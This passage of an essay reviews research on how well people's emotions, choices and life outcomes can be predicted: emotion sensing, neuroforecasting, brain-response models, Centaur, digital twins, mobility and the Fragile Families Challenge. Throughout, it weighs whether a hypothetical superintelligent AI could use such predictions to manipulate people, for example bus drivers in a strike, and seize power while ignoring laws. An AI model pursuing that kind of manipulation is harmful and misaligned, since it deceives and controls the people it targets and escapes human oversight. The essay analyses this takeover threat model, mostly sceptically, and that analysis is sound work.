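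Both sets of results can be true. A classifier can learn how bodies respond within one laboratory, where everyone sits in the same chair and watches the same clips. But a manipulator would have to work in places like depots, and the classifier may fail there if anger produces different responses than it does in a laboratory, as Siegel's pooled data suggest.

The same dispute exists about faces. In 2019 Barrett and four colleagues, who had started out with different views, reviewed more than 1,000 papers on facial expression. They agreed that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance. But adults scowl less than about 30% of the time when they are angry, and they also scowl when concentrating or after hearing a bad joke. Barrett's group concluded that software can detect a scowl but can't reliably infer anger from it.

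Suppose, as a rough illustration, that drivers are angry 10% of the time, and that they scowl 30% of the time when angry and 10% of the time when not. Out of 1,000 moments, there will be 30 scowls from angry drivers and 90 from drivers who aren't angry. A camera system that classifies every scowl as anger will be wrong in three out of four of those cases and will miss 70 of the 100 angry moments, which gives an F1 score of 0.27. It would do better if it also had data on what had just happened to the driver, but then much of the information would come from the event rather than the face.

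Alan Cowen and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in 2021 after using software to analyse 6 million videos from 144 countries. They found that 16 kinds of facial expression tended to occur in similar situations across the world, such as weddings or sports events. This is good evidence that facial expressions vary with the situation in regular ways, but nobody asked the people in the videos what they felt.

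### Mood and stress in daily life

Stress should be easier to detect than anger because detecting it requires only a measure of arousal. In a 2018 study by Philip Schmidt and colleagues, 15 people wore chest and wrist sensors while they rested, watched funny clips, or gave a speech and did mental arithmetic in front of a panel. The researchers labeled the recordings only by what the person was doing. Models trained on the other participants' data could distinguish a person's stressful task from the other two activities with up to 93% accuracy.

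Accuracy falls when people leave the laboratory. Karen Hovsepian and colleagues trained a stress detector on 21 people in 2015 and tested it on others. In a second laboratory study, it detected 89% of stressful periods and gave false alarms in 5% of calm ones. When 20 people wore the sensors for a week of ordinary life, it agreed with their reports of stress 72% of the time. Some of the drop comes from climbing stairs, drinking coffee and loose sensor straps, and some arises because the detector was now judged against what people said they felt.

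Commercial watches may do worse. In 2025 Björn Siepe, Eiko Fried and colleagues reported on nearly 800 students in the Netherlands who wore Garmin watches for three months and answered questions four times a day. The watches' stress scores had almost no relation to the stress students reported, and for about a quarter of the students, the scores tended to be lower when they reported more stress. The watches did better on sleep, and somewhat better on tiredness. The manufacturer hadn't developed its formula on these students, so the study was a fair test of how well it worked on new people. The stress scores may still have reflected something real, because stress is only one cause of a fast heartbeat.

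Mood predictions can also seem highly accurate because they are judged against a weak comparison. Orianna DeMasi, Konrad Kording and Benjamin Recht pointed out in 2017 that some people are usually cheerful and others usually low, so a program that always predicts a person's average mood can explain more than 80% of the variance in some mood measures, even though it can't detect any change in that person's mood. They found that about 77% of the studies they reviewed had ignored this baseline, and proposed that researchers report "user lift", which is how much better a model predicts mood than each person's average does.

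Phone data have not always passed that kind of test. Robert LiKamWa and colleagues reported in 2013 that software could infer a user's daily mood from calls, messages, app use and location with 66% accuracy at first, and 93% after two months of training on that user's data. Joost Asselbergs and colleagues tried to reproduce this with 27 people in 2016. Their personal models were right 55% to 76% of the time, but naive rules that ignored the phone data did better.

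Knowing drivers' average anxiety could still help an AI choose which of them to frighten, though it could learn this by asking them a few questions. But feedback control would require adjusting each message to a driver's mood at the time, and these systems have so far predicted such short-term changes badly.

### Forecasting a market from a few brains

Researchers have also used brain scans to forecast what large groups will do, which is called neuroforecasting. In *From Neural Responses to Population Behavior*, Falk, Berkman and Lieberman (2012) showed smokers three television campaigns for a telephone line that helps people quit. The participants were 31 heavy smokers in Los Angeles who wanted to stop, according to the University of Oregon's *A few individual brains may predict the behaviors of larger populations*. When the campaigns later ran, each increased calls, by between 2.8 and 32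 times compared with a month without advertising. Activity in a region of the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, had correctly ranked the campaigns by how much they would increase calls, while the smokers' own guesses had ranked them in exactly the reverse order, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Small "Neural Focus Groups" Predict Anti-Smoking Ad Campaign Success*.

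Three campaigns can be ranked in only six orders, so a random ranking would be right one time in six. The result needed testing with many more items. Genevsky and colleagues ran such a test with 36 films, half of which later reached their funding targets. A model based on participants' choices and ratings classified the outcomes with 52.9% accuracy, no better than chance. A model based on activity in selected brain regions reached 59.1%, and one based on the whole brain reached 67%. In a second study with 32 new participants and 36 new films, accuracy was 55.8% for the behavioural model and 61.1% for the model based on selected regions.

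Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, explain such results with an idea from economics. The value that person *i* places on option *o* has a part that most people share and a part that is peculiar to that person:

U(i, o) = V_shared(o) + V_own(i, o).

A person's choice depends on both parts. The nucleus accumbens, a small structure deep in the brain that responds to the prospect of a reward, seems to reflect mostly the shared part, so its activity predicts one participant's choice poorly but may still help predict what thousands of strangers will do. In the Kickstarter study, activity in the medial prefrontal cortex also predicted individual choices but not market outcomes, even though activity in the same region had predicted the results of the smoking campaigns.

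It is uncertain whether brain scans predict better than cheaper methods. Across the 36 films, brain data beat behaviour by 6 percentage points, or about two films. The main picture on the project page was a stronger clue. Films whose picture showed a face reached their target 83% of the time, compared with 50% for those with mostly text and 17% for those with a place. There were equal numbers of each kind, so someone who bet on every face, bet against every place and tossed a coin for the rest would have been right about 72% of the time. This isn't a fair comparison, because nobody could have known that rule beforehand, and the brain signal still added information after the researchers allowed for the type of picture. But an AI with thousands of past campaigns to study could look for clues of this kind without scanning anyone.

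Genevsky and colleagues (2025) compared brain data from earlier studies of crowdfunding and online videos with choices made by new internet samples, 2,956 people for the crowdfunding projects and 992 for the videos. The table gives each model's R-squared.

| What the model used | Crowdfunding | Online videos |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory participants' choices | 0.099 | 0.005 |
| Their brain activity | 0.252 | 0.216 |
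| Both | 0.311 | 0.227 |

Even an R-squared of 0.25 reduces the typical error by only about 13%. Scanning 20 to 25 people was enough to find the effect. Brain data had the clearest advantage over participants' choices when the internet sample differed from the laboratory sample in age, income and similar traits. For the quarter of the crowdfunding sample that most resembled the scanned participants, choices did almost as well, with an R-squared of 0.194 against 0.209 for brain data. A manipulator could therefore gain some of this benefit by polling a more representative group. The internet samples also represented the original markets poorly, since their preferences correlated with the real outcomes at only 0.12 for crowdfunding and 0.24 for videos.

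Independent results are similar in size. Kislov, Shestakova and colleagues showed 22 customers of a restaurant chain photographs of 78 dishes (*The prediction of market-level food choices by the neural valuation signal*, 2023). Activity in the ventral striatum, the area that contains the nucleus accumbens, correlated at 0.28 with the following year's sales, or about 8% of the variance. Adding price, portion size, choices and survey answers raised this to 33%. Cooper, Coronel and colleagues pooled the raw data from 16 fMRI studies of advertising, health and political messages (*Brain activity explains message effectiveness*, 2025). PsyPost's *Neuroimaging data reveals a common currency for effective communication* reports that activity in regions people use to think about other people's minds predicted how well messages did with the public, even after controlling for survey answers.

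EEG would be far cheaper, but it can't easily reach deep structures such as the nucleus accumbens. *Predicting entrepreneur fundraising success from focus group EEG data*, published in 2026, recorded 28 people as they watched business pitches and used the results to predict the interest of 497 others. The prediction relied on the difference in alpha waves, a slow rhythm, between the left and right front of the brain. *From metric to model*, a September 2026 paper on methods for predicting consumers, describes an earlier study in which only the faster gamma waves were significantly related to what people would pay for products. When researchers can choose among several rhythms and many moments in a recording, some will match the outcome by luck, so these findings need replication with the measure fixed in advance.

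Even a reliable neuroforecast would help mainly with choosing between messages. A manipulator could use it to predict which of three advertisements will bring in the most calls, but not who will call or what to put in a more effective fourth one. Emily Falk, who led the smoking study, said her team did not yet know which features of the advertisements the brain was responding to.

### Models that predict the brain's response

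Software that could predict the scans would remove the need to recruit volunteers. The Algonauts Project runs a contest every two years to predict brain activity, and *Predicting Brain Responses To Natural Movies With Multimodal LLMs* (2025) describes that year's contest. The organisers released almost 80 hours of fMRI from each of four people who had watched the sitcom *Friends* and several films, and withheld the responses to another season and six other films. A team from Meta beat 262 others with a model called TRIBE. The model passes a video's pictures, sound and dialogue through three existing AI models and learns to predict brain activity from their outputs (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, *TRIBE*, 2025).

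The second version, TRIBE v2, uses far more data. In *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026) assembled more than 1,000 hours of fMRI from 720 people. They trained the model on 25 of them, each scanned for many hours, and tested it on the rest. It predicted a new group's average response better than most members' own recordings did. In the best dataset, its correlation with the group average was close to 0.4, about twice that of the typical member. The model may therefore be a better guide to an audience's average brain response to a clip than a scan of one viewer. It also reproduced classic laboratory findings, such as which areas respond to faces and which to written words. Its accuracy rose with more training data and showed no sign of levelling off.

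The model predicted individuals' brain responses less well. To capture how one person's brain differs from the average, d'Ascoli and colleagues had to train the model further on up to an hour of that person's own scans. They also describe a more basic limit. The model treats the brain as a passive observer, not "as an active agent producing behavior", so it predicts how the visual cortex will respond to a beer advertisement but not whether the viewer will buy a beer.

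Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay*, tested whether the predicted responses are nevertheless related to behaviour. They ran the model on the first minute of each of 48 popular YouTube videos. For each second, they combined its predictions for 20,484 points on the brain's surface into one number, the square root of their average square, to measure how strongly the video should be driving the brain. They then compared these numbers with YouTube's record of which moments viewers replay most.

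Viewers often replay a video's opening, and predicted brain activity tends to change over the course of a clip, so the two can correlate for reasons unrelated to content. Sahu and Pandey therefore removed the smooth trend from both before comparing them. The remaining correlation averaged 0.058, too small to distinguish from zero, and the soundtrack's loudness correlated with replays about as strongly, at 0.040. Unreliable replay data can't explain the weak correlation, since the noise ceiling was about 0.9. The model's output also had no clear relation to a video's views or likes.

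They also trained a second model to estimate replays from the predicted brain activity. It reached a correlation of 0.47 on videos it had not seen, which at first seemed much better than the earlier result. But a rule that ignored the brain activity and predicted the average replay curve of the other videos also scored 0.47. With a stricter correction for timing, the trained model fell to 0.14, and its predictions matched an unrelated video just as well as the right one. The 0.47 alone would have appeared to show that software can read engagement from a simulated brain.

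Sahu and Pandey suggest that averaging causes the failure, because a model that learns the typical response discards differences between people and moments that may affect behaviour. They acknowledge gaps in their test. It left out the nucleus accumbens, the region with the best record in neuroforecasting, because the model they used covered only the brain's surface. TRIBE v2 can also predict deeper structures, though two to three times less accurately. All 48 videos were already popular, and the sample was too small to rule out a correlation below about 0.14.

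We should expect an effect of roughly that size. If a predicted response correlates at 0.4 with the real one, and the real one correlates at 0.28 with sales, as it did for the restaurant dishes, the prediction would correlate with sales at about 0.4 × 0.28 = 0.11, unless it was also related to sales in some other way. That is about 1% of the variance, which is too little for a plan that needs particular people to act as predicted. It could still make money for a company that shows a billion advertisements, but such a company has little use for a simulated brain because it can measure directly which version people click on.

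### How common such sensing is and what the law forbids

Body sensors are much more widespread than brain sensors. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, about one in five American adults said they regularly wore a smartwatch or fitness tracker. Nearly all smartphones also have a camera, a microphone and a motion sensor. An fMRI scanner weighs several tonnes and requires a person to lie still inside it. Consumer EEG headbands exist, but few people wear one all day. Some companies have also scaled back emotion recognition. In 2022, Microsoft announced that it would withdraw the feature of its face-analysis service that inferred emotional states, citing the lack of scientific agreement on what an emotion is.

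The best-known legal limit is in the European Union's AI Act, which since February 2025 has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a heartbeat. A bus company cannot use wristbands to find out which drivers are angry, but it can use a system that detects tiredness, which the Act treats as a physical state and not an emotion. Software that infers a driver's mood only from the wording of his emails also falls outside the definition. Outside work and education, such as in shops or political advertising, the Act permits emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk and requires those who use it to tell the people exposed to it.

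Other laws protect the data instead of forbidding the inference. The European Union's general data protection law restricts the use of health data and of biometric data that identify people. Since 2008, Illinois has required companies to get consent before collecting face scans or voiceprints. Colorado and California extended their privacy laws to data from the nervous system in 2024, and Chile's constitution has protected brain activity since 2021.

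A superintelligence trying to take power would presumably ignore these laws, but it would still depend on sensors that other people had installed and labelled records they had collected. Where employers can't legally collect data on drivers' emotions, it would have less to steal. The laws do little about what people reveal voluntarily, and someone who types "I'm furious about the new rota" into a chatbot has revealed more than a wristband could measure.

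## Models that predict choices in experiments and surveys

Language models can learn from records of what people have written, answered and chosen, which are much cheaper to collect than brain scans. Researchers have used these models to predict what a particular person will choose or answer, but the models have been much better at predicting the average answer of a group.

### How a language model predicts a choice

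To predict whether a participant in an experiment will press J or F next, a researcher can give a language model a text that contains the instructions, the participant's earlier presses and what each one earned, and that stops just before the next press. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so its probabilities for "J" and "F" are its prediction.

Researchers can use a model as it is and simply give it a text about the person, which is called prompting. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on records of real choices. The training program adjusts the model's settings slightly after each batch of examples, so that the choices people actually made become more probable. The usual score is the average negative log-likelihood,

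L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th choice that someone really made. Lower is better. A model that gives two options equal odds scores 0.69, and e^(−L) turns any score back into a typical probability.

Earlier programs learned from choices alone. Lin, Bouneffouf and Cecchi (2022), in *Predicting human decision making in psychological tasks with recurrent neural networks*, used 8,257 records of people playing the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Their network matched the share of players who cooperated in each round almost exactly, but made mistakes about individual players. It could not be applied to any other game, whereas a language model can be given the rules of a new one.

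### Centaur

In *Centaur* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues built one model for many kinds of experiment. They turned 160 psychology experiments, with 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people, into text and used it to fine-tune Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta. They left Llama's original parameters unchanged and trained a set of added parameters equal to 0.15% of that number, which took about five days on one graphics chip.

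The researchers kept back a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur scored 0.44 on these people (lower is better), compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. These scores mean that Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, while the specialist models assigned about 57%. Centaur beat the specialist models in all but one experiment.

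Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on tasks that weren't in its training data. In one, a story about magic carpets replaced the usual story about spaceships, and Centaur scored 0.51 against 0.61 for a specialist model. In another, people chose among three gambling options, and Centaur scored 0.42 against 0.98. This second task differed only slightly from the training data, which included similar tasks with two options and with more than three.

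The hardest test used logic questions based on the American law-school admission test. Centaur scored 1.65 and Llama 1.92, where lower is better. Questions in the real test have five possible answers, and giving each a 20% chance scores 1.61. If the experiment kept that format, Centaur predicted people's answers slightly less well than blind guessing would.

### What critics found when they changed the tasks

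In 2025, Wei Liu and Nai Ding tested whether Centaur was using the instructions. They deleted the instructions in some runs and replaced them in others with an order to always give the same letter. A person would obey that order, so a model using the instructions should have stopped predicting the original choices. Centaur often kept predicting them, and in some tasks it still beat the specialist models. It did best with the true instructions, so it was using them to some extent. But much of its success must have come from patterns in people's sequences of choices, like the habits that let a simple program predict button presses about as well as a brain scanner.

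Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues gave Centaur tasks that exceed human limits. It could repeat up to 256 digits in a memory test, where people manage about seven, and produce reaction times of one millisecond.

To rehearse a campaign, a manipulator would have to simulate a person through a long series of choices, feeding each simulated choice back into the model. Small errors can add up because each prediction depends on the last. Binz and colleagues ran simulations of this kind in three tasks and found that Centaur behaved much like people, including in how widely their strategies varied. In their own tests in 2025, Sabrina Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur predicted single choices well, but its simulated behaviour differed systematically from real behaviour.

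Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a single theory of the human mind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) examines how to interpret that claim, since a model may copy people's behaviour without working as their minds do. A manipulator wouldn't care about the mechanism if the predictions were accurate. But Lucas's warning about patterns in past behaviour would apply to a model that relies on habits from old experiments.

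### Simulated persons and the noise ceiling

Centaur predicts a person's next move in a task from their earlier moves in the same task. A simulated person, or digital twin, is a language model set up to answer as a particular individual would, including on questions nobody has yet asked them. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) made 1,052 of them in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. An AI interviewer talked to each participant for two hours about their life and opinions. Park and colleagues then put the whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person.

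The participants and their simulations answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. They gave the same answer 68.85% of the time. The participants took the survey again two weeks later and matched their own earlier answers only 81.25% of the time. Dividing one figure by the other gives

68.85 / 81.25 = 0.847,

which is why people often describe these simulations as 85% accurate. They were wrong about almost a third of the answers.

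The 85% also includes matches that would occur by chance. Random guessing would have matched 27.03% of the answers, or 33% on the same measure. The simulations closed 77% of the gap between guessing and the participants' own consistency ((68.85 − 27.03) / (81.25 − 27.03)).

A predictor can be right about people more often than they repeat their own answers. Suppose a woman says yes to a question nine times out of ten. Her answers on two occasions will agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, but always predicting "yes" will be right 90% of the time. In general, if someone's two answers agree with probability r, the best possible predictor is right with a probability between r and √r, assuming that the person's views haven't changed in between and that they aren't just remembering what they said before. For r = 0.8125, the best possible accuracy is between 81% and 90%, so the simulations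 reached between 76% and 85% of it.

If all the decisions a manipulator had to predict were as noisy as these answers, even the best possible predictor would be right at most about 90% of the time, which is too low for a plan that needs many correct predictions in a row. But people probably make important decisions more consistently than they answer survey questions they have hardly thought about. A manipulator could also focus on people whose answers are stable. Some of the inconsistency may come from moods or recent news, which a better-informed predictor could take into account.

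Park and colleagues have since repeated the test with Claude Opus 5.5, a much more capable model than the original GPT-4o. Given only the interviews, it matched 69.4% of answers, hardly more than before, though the comparison is rough because the scoring seems to have changed slightly between the two versions. When the model also had participants' answers to other survey questions, it matched about 73%. Better information about each person therefore helped more than a better model did, which counts somewhat against the idea that intelligence alone would make people predictable.

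| Test | Simulation from interview and surveys | Simple comparison | Same person two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude questions, share matched | 73% | 61% (simulation given only demographics) | 80% |
| Personality, average error on a 1 to 5 scale | 0.47 | 0.65 (average for everyone) | 0.30 |
| Games with real money, average error on a 0 to 1 scale | 0.29 | 0.28 (average for everyone) | 0.21 |

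Some of the success in predicting attitudes involves little foresight. In the interviews, people directly answered about one in ten of the survey questions and gave a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work.

### How well twins tell people apart

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) created *Twin-2K-500*, a public dataset for building and testing digital twins. They asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and much else, which took each person about two and a half hours over four sessions. The last session repeated 88 of the questions, and people's new answers predicted their earlier ones with 81.72% accuracy.

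This figure looks like Park's but is easier to reach, because Toubia and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses. If someone answers 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the prediction is 4, the error is two steps out of a possible six, so the accuracy is 67%. A twin that answered 4 for everyone would score at least 50% on such a question, despite containing no information about how people differ.

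In 2025, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues ran 19 new studies on people from this panel and on their twins, and checked whether people whose twins gave higher answers also gave higher answers themselves. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation was only about 0.2, which corresponds to 4% of the variance. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's. Detailed personal data made the twins somewhat better at ranking people but barely improved predictions of their exact answers.

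*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), which also used the Twin-2K-500 data, points out that twins face a noise ceiling too, so a low correlation is partly due to noise in people's answers. But noise can't explain most of the gap, because a perfect predictor could reach a correlation of about 0.7 even if two answers by the same person correlated at just 0.5.

Park's results are better than Peng's partly because one attitude is often a good clue to another, while Peng's studies covered more varied tasks. Someone who wants lower taxes, for example, will probably also want less government spending. Like Peng, Park and colleagues found that a simulation given only a person's demographics was closer to a generic simulation than to the person. It matched the person 61% of the time and a simulation with no information about anyone 75% of the time. With the interviews and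 surveys added, it matched the person 73% of the time and the generic simulation 64% of the time.

Revista Bula's *IA já consegue prever o que você vai curtir nas redes* describes a larger study, which *Scientific Reports* published in September 2026. Researchers asked 1,511 adults in Serbia how they would react to 56 invented social media posts and had 27 AI models predict the reactions. The models were right 70.7% of the time on average, but always predicting the most common reaction would have been right about 79.3% of the time. Giving the models fuller profiles of the participants made almost no difference. In a second test, the models predicted only whether a person would like or dislike each post. The best models were about 65.5% accurate when likes and dislikes counted equally, compared with 50% for guessing.

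### Predicting the results of experiments

Social-science experiments usually measure an average effect, such as how much reading a message increases people's support for a policy. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, used GPT-4 to simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. The real experiments had 105,165 participants and measured 476 effects. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, and GPT-4 did at least as well as human forecasters. For unpublished studies, which could not have been in its training data, the correlation was 0.90.

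*Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar finding for a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the real effects at 0.89, the combined forecasts of 119 experts at 0.87, and the older GPT-3.5's at only 0.07. Using a better model greatly improved the forecasts here, but it hardly improved Park's interview-based predictions of individuals.

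Predicted effects can correlate perfectly with real ones and still all be five times too large. In the five experiments that Park and colleagues repeated with Claude Opus 5.5, the simulated effects correlated with the real ones at 0.92 but were typically 4.9 times too large. This is partly because researchers divide an effect by how much people's answers vary, and simulated people's answers vary too little. A manipulator could use such predictions to pick the best of several messages, but might expect to move five times as many people as it really would.

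Tailoring a message to each person is harder because it requires predicting interactions, where the effect of one thing depends on another. For instance, a warning about lost pay might turn drivers with children against a strike but make single drivers more supportive of it. *The AI interviewer* cites a study by Cui and colleagues that repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions.

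Most of these studies measured answers to questions. Chen and colleagues instead tested GPT-4 on 276 field experiments, which observe what people do in ordinary life, and it chose the correct outcome about 78% of the time. The experiments came from published economics research, so some of the results may have been in GPT-4's training data. *Simulating Public Opinion* reports that GPT-4's accuracy was very uneven, and lower for studies about gender or those conducted outside Western countries.

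Fine-tuning a model on people's real answers can improve its predictions of how whole groups will respond. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a fairly small model on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. For studies that were not in its training data, the model's predicted distributions of answers were 36% closer to the real ones than the same model's predictions without fine-tuning.

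*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports one of the strongest results so far for public opinion. Its model, which can run on a laptop, correctly predicted the direction of 84.3% of the differences between groups, compared with 82.9% for Claude Opus 5 and 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics. But the improvement over cruder methods was small. On questions kept out of training, about 4.5% of people in the model's predictions would have had to change their answer to match the real results, compared with 5.6% if the national figures were used for every group.

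Models can get even average answers wrong. Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2026) compares a survey of American adults with digital twins of the respondents, one set made with GPT-5.1 and another with Claude Opus 4.6. It lists 23 questions on which at least one set came within 5 percentage points of the real answers on average, including approval of President Trump and concern about housing costs. But the two models did well on different questions, and without the real survey nobody could have known which model to trust on each question.

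### Why averages are easier

Like the value that someone places on a film, a person's answer to a survey question has a shared part and a personal part, with noise added:

yᵢ = m + dᵢ + eᵢ.

Here m is the average answer, dᵢ is how person i usually differs from the average, and eᵢ is noise that makes the same person answer differently on another day. Across a large group, dᵢ and eᵢ mostly cancel out, as they did for the coin-tossing voters, so a forecaster who knows only m can predict the group's average almost perfectly while knowing nothing about how individuals differ.

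Language models learn from text by huge numbers of people, which provides plenty of evidence about the average, m. It provides much less about dᵢ, which depends on things that a questionnaire or interview may not cover. If a model's estimate of m is wrong, the error shifts everyone's prediction in the same direction, and simulating more people doesn't reduce it.

TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT isn't just predicting words anymore* describes a study in which researchers had GPT-4 write personality questions based on an astrology textbook and estimate the average answer to each before 600 people answered them. The estimates correlated with the real averages at 0.85. GPT-4 only had to recognise which descriptions most people like to apply to themselves, so the result doesn't depend on astrology being true. The researchers warned that predicting averages didn't show that the questions could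 measure differences between individuals.

### From answers to costly acts

A manipulator usually wants people to do something, and what people say they would do is weak evidence of what they will do. In the early 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple, and only one of 251 hotels and restaurants turned them away. When he later wrote to ask the same businesses whether they would accept Chinese guests, more than 90% of those that replied said no, which is easier to do in a letter than in person.

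The same gap between intentions and behaviour appears when somebody changes people's minds. In 2006, Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran pooled 47 experiments that had succeeded in changing people's intentions. On average, intentions changed by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. An AI that measured its success by what people said they intended to do would therefore tend to overestimate its effect on their behaviour.

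Simulations of people are least accurate when money is at stake. Park and colleagues had participants play five games for real payments, deciding, for example, how much to share with a stranger or pay into a common pot. None of the prompted simulations was clearly better than predicting the average choice for everyone, and adding interviews and surveys didn't help. The simulations too strongly favored whichever choice earned the most money. A fine-tuned model reduced the average error to 0.24, but did so by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

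Park and colleagues suggest that interviews show how people see themselves and what they say they value, but not how they act when money or reputation is involved. The sums in economic games are also small. A bus driver loses nothing by telling a survey that he would join a strike, but a real strike might cost him several weeks' pay. If he changed his mind when the rent was due, a simulation that had copied his survey answers perfectly would still predict his behavior incorrectly.

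## Predicting what happens in individual lives

Researchers have also tried to predict what people do outside surveys and laboratory games. They can predict daily routines fairly well, such as where someone will be at ten o'clock tonight, but they are much worse at predicting life-changing events, such as having a child or losing a home.

### Where people will be in an hour

The best-known estimate of how predictable people's routines are comes from *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* (Song, Qu and colleagues, 2010), which used three months of records from 50,000 mobile phone users. Each call record showed the nearest phone tower, and a tower covered about 3 square kilometres on average. The paper estimated how often the best possible program could use a person's past movements to predict which tower they would be near in the next hour.

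Their method starts from entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If p(i) is the share of time someone spends in place *i*, the entropy of their whereabouts is

S = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i).

Someone who picked one of 64 places at random every hour would have an entropy of 6 bits. But people prefer a few places and visit them in a regular order. When Song and colleagues accounted for both patterns, the typical user's entropy fell to 0.8 bits, which is equivalent to choosing at random between 2^0.8, or about 1.74, places.

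They converted entropy into a limit on accuracy with a result from information theory called Fano's inequality. Suppose a program is right with probability Π and the user visits N places. Once the program has made its guess, it is still uncertain whether the guess is right, which accounts for at most H(Π) bits, where H is the function that gave the remaining uncertainty about a button press. If the guess is wrong, the user could be in any of the other N − 1 places, which adds at most log₂(N − 1) bits. The highest possible accuracy, Π_max, therefore solves

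S = H(Π_max) + (1 − Π_max) log₂(N − 1).

With 64 places and an accuracy of 93%, the right-hand side is about 0.8 bits, which is the typical user's entropy. The limit was close to 93% for nearly everyone, including people who regularly travelled hundreds of kilometres.

The 93% in Northeastern University's press release, *Human behavior is 93 percent predictable, research shows* (2010), is an upper limit on how accurately one kind of behaviour, where people go, could be predicted. No program had reached it at the time. Simply guessing that users would be wherever they usually were at that hour of the week was right about 70% of the time, and about 90% at night, when most people are at home. The limit also applies only to the next time step, and *Examining the Limits of Predictability of Human Mobility* warns against confusing it with how far ahead anyone can predict.

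The figure also depends heavily on the size of the areas and the length of the time steps. Someone in a large area will almost certainly still be there a minute later, so large areas and short steps push the limit towards 100%. Ikanovic and Mollgaard (2016), in *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility*, tested this with location data from the phones of 604 people in Denmark. With areas and time steps similar to Song's, the limit was 95.5%, but predicting that people would stay where they were was right 88.3% of the time. For moves between places alone, the limit fell to 71.1%, and predicting that each person would go where they most often went from their current location was right 39.8% of the time.

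Even these limits are only estimates. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *BER-PEF*, point out that nobody can observe the true limit in real data, and that it changes with the information the predictor has. Short records cause further problems. De Sojo, Lehmann and Alessandretti (2026), in *The limits of visitation entropy as a summary of mobility patterns*, studied 543,155 smartphone users and found that the number of places a person had visited and the number of visits in the record explained 90.7% of the variation in the simpler kind of entropy, which ignores the order of visits. Actual predictions have also fallen far short of the theoretical limits. *Dynamic predictability and activity-location contexts in human mobility* reports that models were right only 10% to 15% of the time on data with limits of 70% to 90%.

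A manipulator could use someone's routine to decide when and where to approach them. If a bus driver is at home every Tuesday evening, an AI can expect to reach him there next Tuesday. But his routine is little help in predicting how he will vote on a strike, since he may have voted on one only once or twice in his life.

### Six outcomes at age 15

The first large test of predicting life events was the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020. It used data from a study of thousands of American children born around 2000, many to unmarried parents. The organisers gave 160 teams of researchers 12,942 variables per family, collected between the child's birth and age 9, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, whether the family had trouble paying for basic needs, whether it had been evicted, and whether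 the child's main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training.

The best models reached an R-squared of about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other outcomes. The organisers also built a simple comparison model with four variables chosen by an expert on families. The best entries beat it only modestly, although teams could use thousands of variables and any method.

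These results could mean that lives are inherently hard to predict, or only that the survey asked the wrong questions or included too few families. To find out, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families. They chose many of these families because the child's grades had turned out much better or worse than the best model predicted.

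They divided the error into two parts. Let Y be a child's grades, X the family's survey answers and f(X) the model's prediction. Then

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E(Y | X))²].

The first term on the right is how much grades vary among children whose survey answers are identical. The second is how far the model's prediction is from the average grade of such children. Suppose three children have identical answers and grades of 2, 3 and 4, and the model predicts 2.7 for each. The average squared error is 0.76. Of this, 0.67 comes from the differences between the children and 0.09 from the model predicting 2.7 instead of their average, 3. Better algorithms or data from more families could remove only the 0.09.

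Lundberg and colleagues call the first part irreducible error and the second learning error. Their irreducible error is irreducible only for a given set of questions, so it includes some error that better questions could remove. They traced it to three sources:

- **Events after the survey.** Bella had a stable, happy childhood, but then her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. Bella began to struggle at school and eventually dropped out. None of this had happened when the researchers collected the data at age 9.
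- **Things the survey didn't ask about.** Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities when Lola was young, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning and her grandparents gave her a home. Her grades averaged 3.75 on a scale from 1 to 4, while the model had predicted 3.04.
- **Things the survey measured too crudely.** Hennessey said she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available. In fact they fought physically, and her mother sometimes threw her out of the house. The model predicted 2.71, and she got 1.25.

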